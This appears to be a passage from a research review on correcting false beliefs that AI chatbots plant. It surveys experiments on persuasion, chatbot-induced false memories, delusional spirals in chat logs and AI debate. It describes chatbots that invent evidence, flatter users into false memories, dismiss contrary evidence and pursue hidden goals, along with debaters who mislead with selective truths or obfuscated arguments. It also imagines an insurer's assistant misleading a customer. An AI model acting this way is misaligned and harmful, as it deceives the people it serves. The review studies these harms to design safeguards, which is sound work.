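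Researchers measure a correction's effect by comparing people who read the false explanation and its correction with people who read only the explanation and people who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically makes people rely less on the false explanation, but often still more than people who never read the explanation. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the reduction as slight and notes that some retractions did nothing. It also cites work in which a retraction made people rely on the falsehood more, though other studies dispute this.

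According to *Debunking health myths on the internet*, the best-supported explanation is that people build a mental model of how an event came about. A retraction removes the cause from that model without supplying another, and people may prefer a complete but false story to one with a gap in it. The insurer's letter leaves the customer with such a gap. If the insurer added that the assessor had found a sudden burst, she would have another cause to replace the leak.

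Other explanations concern memory. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how people may confuse the source of a falsehood with the source of its correction, or recall the claim without recalling that it was false. A correction also usually has to repeat the claim, which makes the claim more familiar, and people can mistake familiarity for truth.

A bare retraction should fail at once if the main problem is the gap in the story, but it may work at first and fail weeks later if the main problem is memory. An evaluator who asks about the belief only once cannot tell these cases apart.

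The effect appears even with neutral subjects such as warehouse fires, but *Processing political misinformation* describes it as a greater problem when the falsehood supports a person's ideology. The customer has no ideological attachment to the belief that her policy will not pay, and she would gain money by giving it up. Results from political studies may therefore overstate how hard she would be to correct.

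### Corrections that more than reversed the shift

Costello and colleagues corrected every participant to whom a model had argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and was tasked with finding and rebutting each false claim. Afterwards, participants rated their belief a third time.

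An evaluator can summarise the result as the share of the original shift that remains after the correction:

remaining share = (belief after the correction − belief before the chat) ÷ (belief after the chat − belief before the chat).

A share of 1 means the correction had no effect, and 0 means belief returned to its starting level. A negative share means people ended up believing the claim less than they had at the start. A share above 1 means the correction strengthened their belief.

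| | Change during the misleading chat | Change during the correction | Final belief compared with the start | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −19.2 points | −5.81 points | −0.43 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −15.4 points | −3.20 points | −0.27 |

The shares in the last column are calculated directly from the researchers' averages. The changes in each row do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first change for differences in starting belief.

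In Study 4, corrections again written by GPT-4o also reversed the effect of the newer models, so an older model could undo persuasion by more advanced ones, at least when it had the transcript. Participants who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, since their model had been free to invent evidence too. Their belief in the theory stayed low, which suggests that people did not simply move away from whatever the first model had argued.

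### What the remaining share can hide

The false claims may have had a lasting effect even when the share is negative. The corrective conversations gave people facts against the theory, which would probably have lowered belief even in someone who had never heard the case for it. Participants who heard only the case against the theory provide a comparison. In Study 1, their belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level, compared with 5.8 points for people who heard the falsehoods and then the correction. In Study 2, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. Relative to their starting levels, people who heard the falsehoods first thus ended about 6 to 10 points higher than those who heard only the case against.

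This looks like the continued influence effect, but the comparison is rough. The model arguing against a theory could use any argument, including invented evidence, whereas the correcting model had to rebut particular claims. A cleaner test would give the same corrective facts to people who had never heard the false claims.

An average can also hide the fact that a correction failed for some people. Suppose ten customers start at 50 on a false claim and a chat raises them all to 64. After the correction, eight of them fall to 38 and two stay at 64. The average is now 43.2, so the remaining share is −6.8 ÷ 14, or −0.49. That is lower than in either of Costello and colleagues' studies, even though the correction had no effect on two of the ten customers. The evaluator should also report how many people still believe the claim more than they did at the start.

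The result also depends on what the evaluator asks. Costello and colleagues asked people to rate the conspiracy theory itself, but the continued influence effect shows up when people explain something. After a correction, the customer might agree that her policy pays and still tell the claims handler about an old leak that never happened. So an evaluator should ask her what she thinks caused the damage and what she would write on the claim form. A misleading chat can also affect beliefs that never came up in it, so the evaluator should check whether those have recovered too.

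### How long a corrected belief stays corrected

Some evidence suggests that a correction can last for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI system respond to their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

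Later work found the same immediate effect. In Study 1 of the newer experiments, arguing against a theory reduced belief in it by 22%, although Costello and colleagues measured this only on the day of the conversation. Boissin and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that such conversations also reduce belief when people think they are talking with a human.

Participants in the 2024 study already held the beliefs that were corrected, so its result does not show how long a correction lasts when an AI system has planted the belief. The result is still encouraging, because an old belief with reasons behind it is arguably harder to shift than one formed ten minutes earlier.

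A correction can last without making the person better at recognising new falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. After they first judged an item, a GPT-4o chatbot with web search talked them towards the right answer. They then judged new items alone.

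Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items unaided after these conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0, particularly for fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. The evidence that people failed to learn is stronger than the evidence that they lost a skill, because their unaided accuracy before talking to the chatbot did not change significantly. Each unaided test also included only four new items per person.

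Participants had good reason to rely on this chatbot, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items before the study and removed the six it got wrong. A user who learned the same habit from an ordinary chatbot would not have this protection. After correcting the customer about her floor, an evaluator could have the assistant make a new false claim, perhaps about her damaged ceiling, and see whether she checks it.

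### Harder corrections

All of Costello and colleagues' corrections took place under favourable conditions. The table compares these conditions with those the customer might face.

| | In the experiments | For the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Straight after the misleading chat | Weeks later, when she may have forgotten where she heard about the leak |
| Corrector | A model that had read the whole conversation | A broker who knows only that she thinks the policy will not pay |
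| Admission | A notice from the researchers that the AI might have used false information | An insurer that denies any fault |
| Content | Rebuttals of specific false claims | Facts that the assistant left out |
| Opposition | None, because the first model took no further part | An assistant that answers every objection she brings back to it |

Delaying the correction could make it more or less effective. The political persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured had partly faded after a month, so a late correction may have less to undo. But by then the customer may have told her family about the leak, paid for a new floor or missed the deadline for a claim. She would then have more reasons to defend the belief, and changing her mind would do her less good. Costello and colleagues' experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

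A corrector who has not seen the conversation can ask the customer why she believes what she does. The AI system in the 2024 study did much the same, and it weakened beliefs whose origins it had never seen. But it also presented counter-evidence, and Rani and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in a follow-up where the AI tried to persuade people without any. A broker who has not read the assessor's note would also have no counter-evidence to present.

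If the assistant had instead misled her by omission, using only true statements about the slow-leak exclusion and the old stains, a corrector instructed to rebut false claims would have nothing to rebut. The correction would have to add that the assessor attributed the damage to a sudden burst and that the stains were unrelated. Research on the continued influence effect gives some reason for optimism, because this correction would supply a complete alternative story. An omission may be hard to discover but fairly easy to correct once the corrector can read the file. An evaluator could test this by misleading one group with lies and another with selected truths, then showing both groups the same assessor's note.

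The source of a correction may matter too. In Study 1, hearing the case for a conspiracy theory raised participants' trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The correction came from another AI system, so it may have benefited from this added trust in a way that a human's correction might not.

### False details that people think they remember

An AI system can also change what people think they saw or read. These false memories could be unusually hard to correct, because people mistake them for first-hand evidence.

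Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested this with 180 people who each read an article and then joined one of five groups. One group did nothing further with the article. Two groups read a summary of it, one honest and one misleading. The other two discussed it with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The misleading chatbot mixed false details with true ones.

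Hedrih (2026) describes the experiment in a news report, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development, and shoplifting in the UK, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Each group had 36 people. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

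People who talked with the misleading chatbot recalled more false details and fewer true ones than any other group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Hedrih adds that people who talked with the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they remembered. Their low confidence might make them more willing to accept a correction, but the experiment tested only immediate recall.

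*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, involving some of the same researchers, that followed people for a week. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

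One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered them for a chatbot with a fixed script. A third talked with a chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot might praise their attention to detail and add that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. All four groups then answered follow-up questions about the video, and again a week later.

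| Group | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

*Average share of the five false details that participants remembered as true.*

The agreeable chatbot's effect, measured against the group that received no misleading questions, shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points over a week, so about 64% of it remained. The gap narrowed because the comparison group's memories got worse, while those of the people who had talked with the chatbot did not improve. The comparison group may have forgotten parts of the video or picked up false details from the first set of follow-up questions. The last row alone suggests that the false memories lasted in full, so an evaluator who had not followed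 the comparison group would have overestimated how much of the harm after a week came from the chatbot.

The participants in this experiment had seen the evidence themselves, and the chatbot had no privileged information about the robbery. It did have a hidden goal, since nobody told participants that it would agree with whatever they said. An insurer's assistant could use the same method by asking a customer how long she had noticed damp before the pipe burst. If she guessed "a few weeks" and the assistant thanked her for the useful detail, she might later remember damp that was never there. The assessor's note could show her that the pipe burst suddenly, but she would have to weigh it against her own memory.

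Neither experiment included a group that received a correction. The experiments show that a chatbot can create false memories and that some last for a week, but they don't show how easily someone could correct them.

### When the chatbot keeps replying

In laboratory studies, the correction also comes last, whereas a person who hears one at home can go back to the chatbot and ask about it. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this.

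*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real use. It analyses the logs of 19 people with reports of psychological harm from chatbots, covering 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages. The logs with dates covered roughly one to three years. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

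The researchers used a language model to label the messages, but its counts of chatbot messages that dismissed or explained away evidence against the user's preferred story are unreliable. The model gave this label to 6,145 messages, and 16 of the 19 users had received at least five of them. When the researchers checked 20 sampled messages for this label, none received it from a majority of the human raters, and the raters agreed with one another no better than chance. Some of the messages the model had labeled did not mention any opposing evidence.

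In one person's log, the user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the idea that AI was sentient, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Someone who believes this could take further corrections as a sign that the suppression is real.

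Attachment to the chatbot may also make corrections less effective. All 19 users expressed friendship or a similar bond with it. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and long conversations may give people more time to become attached. After learning that the chatbot had been wrong, one participant wrote to it that it might have lied without knowing it, but stayed and forgave it because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

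The logs that Moore and colleagues collected cannot show how often long use leads to delusions, or how often corrections fail, because of how they chose their sample. They recruited people through a survey, publicity, the Human Line Project (a support organisation) and referrals from journalists, and they left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The sample therefore probably excludes people who accepted a correction on the first day, as well as people who are still convinced and see no harm in their beliefs.

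The logs also contain only what people typed and what the chatbot answered. If a relative corrected someone, the logs might not show it, so the researchers could not compare the corrections that worked with those that did not. The researchers also had no formal diagnoses. Psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to conflicting evidence, so even if corrections often failed for these users, they might still work for a customer with a mistaken belief about her insurance.

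### Designing a correction test

An evaluator could study the harder cases by randomly assigning customers to different corrections. The most useful comparisons would change only one condition.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A correction or none, after the same misleading chat | How much the correction helps |
| "There was no slow leak", with or without "the pipe burst suddenly" | Whether people need a replacement explanation |
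| The same corrective facts for customers who had a misleading chat and customers who had none | Whether the falsehood leaves a trace |
| A correction on the same day or three weeks later | Whether delay makes correction harder |
| A corrector who has read the chat or one who has not | Whether it helps to know exactly which claims to answer |
| An assistant that is unavailable after the correction or one that still answers questions | Whether the assistant can win the customer back |

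In each group, the evaluator would ask about the policy and the cause of the damage before and after the chat, after the correction, and a month later. In the final comparison, the evaluator should also record what the customer asks the assistant and how it replies. If the assistant admits its mistake, continued access to it might even help reverse the false belief. If it defends the false claim, the evaluator can see whether the customer trusts the assistant or the corrector.

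Delaying the correction raises an ethical problem, because some participants would leave the laboratory with a false belief. Costello and colleagues therefore corrected people before they left. The warehouse-fire experiments avoid the problem by using invented events, and an evaluator could do the same with an invented insurance policy. Participants could then believe something false about the policy for three weeks without losing any money, although they might care less about the answer than someone with a ruined floor.

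## Giving the user a second informed adviser

A second adviser who had read the same claims file could step in while the customer was still deciding, whereas a correction reaches her after she has formed a false belief. If the insurer's assistant told her only about the slow-leak exclusion and the old stains, the second adviser could quote the assessor's conclusion that the pipe burst suddenly.

Unlike the customer, a second adviser with access to the file can tell what the assistant has left out. If its goal is also to persuade her of the opposing view, it has a reason to look for the facts that the assistant would omit.

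In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debates between AI systems to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They expected debate to favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Consultancy and debate, step by step

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single informed adviser argues to a less informed judge, possibly for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

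In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave advisers a science-fiction story that the judge could not read.

1. The judge sees a question about the story and two possible answers, and states how likely each answer is.
2. In a debate, two advisers who have the story write opening statements at the same time, each for a different answer. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer picked at random, so it is wrong half the time.
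3. Advisers may quote the story. The software highlights word-for-word quotations, so the judge knows that they are genuine.
4. The judge asks questions, revises the probabilities and decides whether to continue.
5. When the judge stops, everyone learns the right answer.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. Judges therefore saw the same amount of text per round in both set-ups. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the quotations in one round could cover less than 2% of a story.

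The highlighting cannot reveal passages that an adviser leaves out, but in a debate the opponent can supply them.

### The first results

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to act as both advisers and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, which had two advisers, and 74% of 96 consultancies, which had one. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

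Consultancy looks worse still once the judges' confidence counts. The researchers scored each judge by

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure loses only 0.15 points if right, but 3.3 if wrong. Someone who said "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have done better by not listening. The penalty for length explains at most about 0.2 of this, and the rest came from judges who were confident and wrong.

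The researchers did not randomly assign sessions to the two set-ups, and they added consultancy several months after the debates began. Changes in who took part could therefore explain some of the 10-point difference.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

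A year later, models had become good enough for debate to help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step picked the most persuasive. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

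| Judge | No advisers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

*Share of questions that judges answered correctly.*

People who could read the story would have answered at least 89% of the questions correctly, so debate almost made up for the judges not having it. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

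Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using AI models as judges. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. If this holds more widely, more persuasive AI will harm people who hear one adviser and help people who hear two.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

In Khan and colleagues' main test, the human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers read the transcript of every mistake and found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Judges often asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, but when none came, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. The customer faces the same difficulty when she asks the assistant whether the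 file contains anything in her favour.

In debates, by contrast, 67% of mistakes came from the debater with the right answer choosing poor quotations, although the story often contained a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered the opponent's arguments. A second adviser with access to the file therefore also has to find the assessor's note among 200 pages and understand why it matters.

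Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they had only about 25 mistakes of each kind to examine. They also found that a quarter of the debates that led to a mistake had ended after one round, before either side could reply to the other. An interface could prevent this by requiring a second round.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had strong beliefs. Of the 68 participants who judged the claims, half broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o acted as the adviser and had relevant scientific sources to cite. Its advantage was greater knowledge of public evidence, which the judges could also have obtained.

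Participants judged a claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with one or two advisers, and then judged the claim again. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
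| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

*Share of claims judged correctly.*

Debate made both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs about 7 points more accurate. Consultancy made people with mainstream beliefs less accurate, while sceptics improved a little. Among sceptics, debate's final lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be chance. The groups differed partly because sceptics were more likely to keep a correct answer when a consultant argued against it: 60.9% did, compared with 39.5% of people with mainstream beliefs.

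Debate seems to have helped judges keep correct answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones. Among judges who began at least 70% confident in a correct answer, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Among judges who began equally confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% switched to the right one after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant. Less confident judges also kept correct answers more often after a debate, with no clear difference in how often they corrected wrong ones. A second adviser may therefore help more before the first has convinced the user than afterwards.

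Judges were overconfident in both set-ups, but less so after debates. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

### How good one adviser must be

These comparisons make the pessimistic assumption that the single adviser is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advisers, so we can calculate how accurate judges would be with an adviser that was right more often. If we pool their figures, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

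If the consultant is right with probability *q*, the judges' accuracy is therefore about

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

This reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. If people respond to each argument as they did in the experiment, a single adviser who is right more often than that would serve them better than a debate, because a debate gives the false answer its own advocate.

A second adviser is therefore most useful when the user has a particular reason to doubt the first. For example, an insurer's assistant may answer 95% of routine questions correctly but be right much less often about expensive claims. The customer would gain little from a debate about the insurer's opening hours but might gain a lot from one about her floor claim.

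### Human judges and weaker models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a more capable adviser helps when there is no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about 10 scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. The judges were 507 people, in five set-ups, and a range of language models. The researchers chose claims so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief about the subject.

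People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the contrast with consultancy is less certain because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

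The researchers also asked another group about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, so the correction may have spread to other beliefs, but the change was not significant.

Model judges gave mixed results. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models also improved when the researchers told them to hold a particular belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, but a company could not assume that a weaker model would judge debates well for a customer.

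All four studies recorded the judge's answer straight after the session, so they do not show whether a correction achieved through debate would last.

### How large the gap must be

The experiments tested different gaps between adviser and judge.

| What the advisers had | Judges | Gain from debate over no advice | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden story (human advisers, 2023) | People | (not measured) | 10 points |
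| A hidden story (GPT-4, 2023) | People | (not measured) | −2 points |
| A hidden story (GPT-4-Turbo, 2024) | People | 28 points | 10 points |
| A hidden story (GPT-4-Turbo, 2024) | Language model | 28 points | 22 points |
| Scientific sources (GPT-4o, 2025) | People | 7 points | 10 points |
| Greater knowledge (Claude Opus 4.5, 2026) | People | 16 points | 9 points |
| Greater knowledge (Claude Opus 4.5, 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 points | 2 points |

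Debate produced its largest gains when the judge had no access to the decisive evidence. Carro and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge must revise an existing belief. Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debates gave it little new information and could still make its answers worse.

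A gap in ability works differently from a gap in evidence. Carro and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge could see all the text. Debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. This would suggest that debate helps in an intermediate range, where the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. Yet the human judges gained from debate even though their gap in ability was probably the largest, so Carro and colleagues treat the idea as tentative.

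This approach may also have an upper limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including debate. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

The customer's case is favourable by these standards. She has none of the evidence, but she could easily understand a sentence saying that the pipe burst suddenly. She would find it harder to judge a dispute about whether the pipe's metal showed signs of fatigue, even if she could read every page.

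### Advisers who share an interest or a mistake

Debaters in experiments disagree because the researchers tell them to. Outside the laboratory, an insurer could supply both advisers, and neither might mention the assessor's note. The insurer could also have a weaker model argue the customer's side. The debate would look fair to the customer, and she might end up more confident in the false answer than if she had heard only one adviser.

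Advisers with opposing goals can still make the same mistake. If both models have learned a wrong interpretation of the phrase "sudden escape of water", neither will point it out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or basic design. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

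The overlap was greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so combining its answers with those of the other 14 lowered accuracy.

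Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3.

A second opinion is less valuable when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, and when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1.2%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong on about 8%, and the chance of error when they agree is 8.3%. In the second case, the customer would feel much more certain after hearing the second adviser agree, although the risk of error would have barely fallen from 10%.

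Discussion between similar models can reinforce false beliefs. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven model judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some to hold a true belief and others a false one. In panels made up of copies of one model, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority, compared with 8.6% of those in a mistaken minority. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed: 11.1% of judges in a correct minority gave in, compared with 27.8% of those in a mistaken minority. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the researchers could not tell whether the models or the personas caused the reversal.

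### Evidence that nobody can quote

Khan and colleagues found that model judges were less accurate in both debates and consultancies when advisers could write arguments but not give verified quotations. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations.

Some knowledge can't be supported by quoting a passage. A model may have learned from thousands of claims that a certain stain pattern means a sudden burst, but have no source to cite. Of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, 26% had a right answer that was hard to show by quotation, and 14% had one that required a large inference from the text.

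Someone also has to verify the quotations. In the experiments, the researchers used neutral software to check them against the full story. In the kitchen case, the insurer holds the file, so someone independent would have to compare each quotation with the original.

Genuine quotations can still mislead. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debaters who created a false impression using only true claims. Their rules at the time required the honest debater to dispute one of the claims, but none was false, so the researchers also let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported. The customer's second adviser would need the same freedom, because it could not deny that the policy excludes slow leaks or that there were old stains.

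### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem when they tested debate with people arguing about physics. A dishonest debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks a number *X*, and makes two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could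 explain why finding the factors is so hard. But they were able to build less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

A debater can argue for a false answer by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues for this claim, then supports it with further claims of the same kind. Some of these claims will be false, so the debater can use them as premises to defend the false answer, but the opponent does not know which claims are false.

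If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest experts sometimes need them too. A sound argument and a flawed one look almost the same to the judge, because in both cases one debater says that a flaw is unlikely and the other says that there must be one somewhere.

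The customer is safer from this than a judge of physics debates, as long as the file contains a short passage that settles the question. Her adviser can then show her the assessor's conclusion, so she does not need to find the faulty step in a long argument about corrosion. She loses this advantage if the assessor reached no conclusion and the two sides have to argue from pressure readings and photographs.

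### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the two debaters have different jobs and the opponent does not have to locate the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true.
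3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to the argument's claims. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it cannot do reliably without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover this way without much more computing power than the prover.

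The guarantee for honest provers also assumes a property called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a true argument depends on 100 independent steps, and the estimator rates each as 99% likely. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To rescue the argument, the prover would have to show for many of the steps that 99% is slightly too low. An argument that rests on several separate pieces of evidence, each strong enough to support the conclusion, would survive such small doubts.

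If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the true answer along with the false ones, so it avoids deceiving the judge but is sometimes no help. How often this would happen on real questions is unknown, because the work is a mathematical proof and not an experiment. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

The proof also assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier formal work on debate, an algorithm did most of the checking and used a person's judgment only a few times. A customer who does the checking herself may get a step wrong.

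### Finding a real second adviser

An adviser can be independent of the insurer's assistant in several ways, and the kind of independence the customer needs depends on what is wrong with the assistant's answer.

| Problem with the first answer | What the second adviser needs | Would asking the same model again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer told the assistant to discourage claims | No instructions from the insurer | Yes, if she reaches the model through another service |
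| The model misread the policy | Different training or expertise | Sometimes, if the mistake was a slip and not a habit |
| The assistant left out the assessor's note | The claims file | No, unless she can give it the note |

Experimental evidence supports the first row. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested a second AI system that watched a conversation and privately warned the user about possible manipulation. The 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire and which fund to buy. The AI adviser achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without this "warden" and 30.4% of the time with it. Both systems came from Google's Gemini Flash line, and the warden was the weaker of the two. A second adviser can evidently expose a hidden goal without being smarter than the first or coming from a different company.

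The warden also treated some honest advice as manipulation, which lowered the success rate of honest advisers by 8.6 percentage points. The warden's success against dishonest advisers may not carry over to cases where the adviser has privileged information. Participants had the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds in front of them, so they could recheck that evidence after a warning. In the kitchen case, a warden could suggest asking for the assessor's report but could not reveal its contents.

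Song's experiment is relevant to the second row. It used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, for the second review worked no better than using the original model again.

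These numbers are provisional. Song is the only author, some of the same-model review data lack original outputs, and Song excluded one set of reviews as too doubtful. The reviewers were also looking for mistakes in a document, and nobody was trying to persuade them that it was correct.

Asking the insurer's assistant to "argue the other side" is the least promising option, because it would still have the insurer's instructions and could choose weak arguments for the customer's case. A general chatbot wouldn't have those instructions, but it would still lack the file. The customer should ask the insurer for the assessor's report before she looks for a cleverer adviser. She could then give the report and the policy to a broker or a different model, without saying what the assistant concluded, and ask which passages count for and against her claim.

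## Choosing safeguards in the system, the interface and the law

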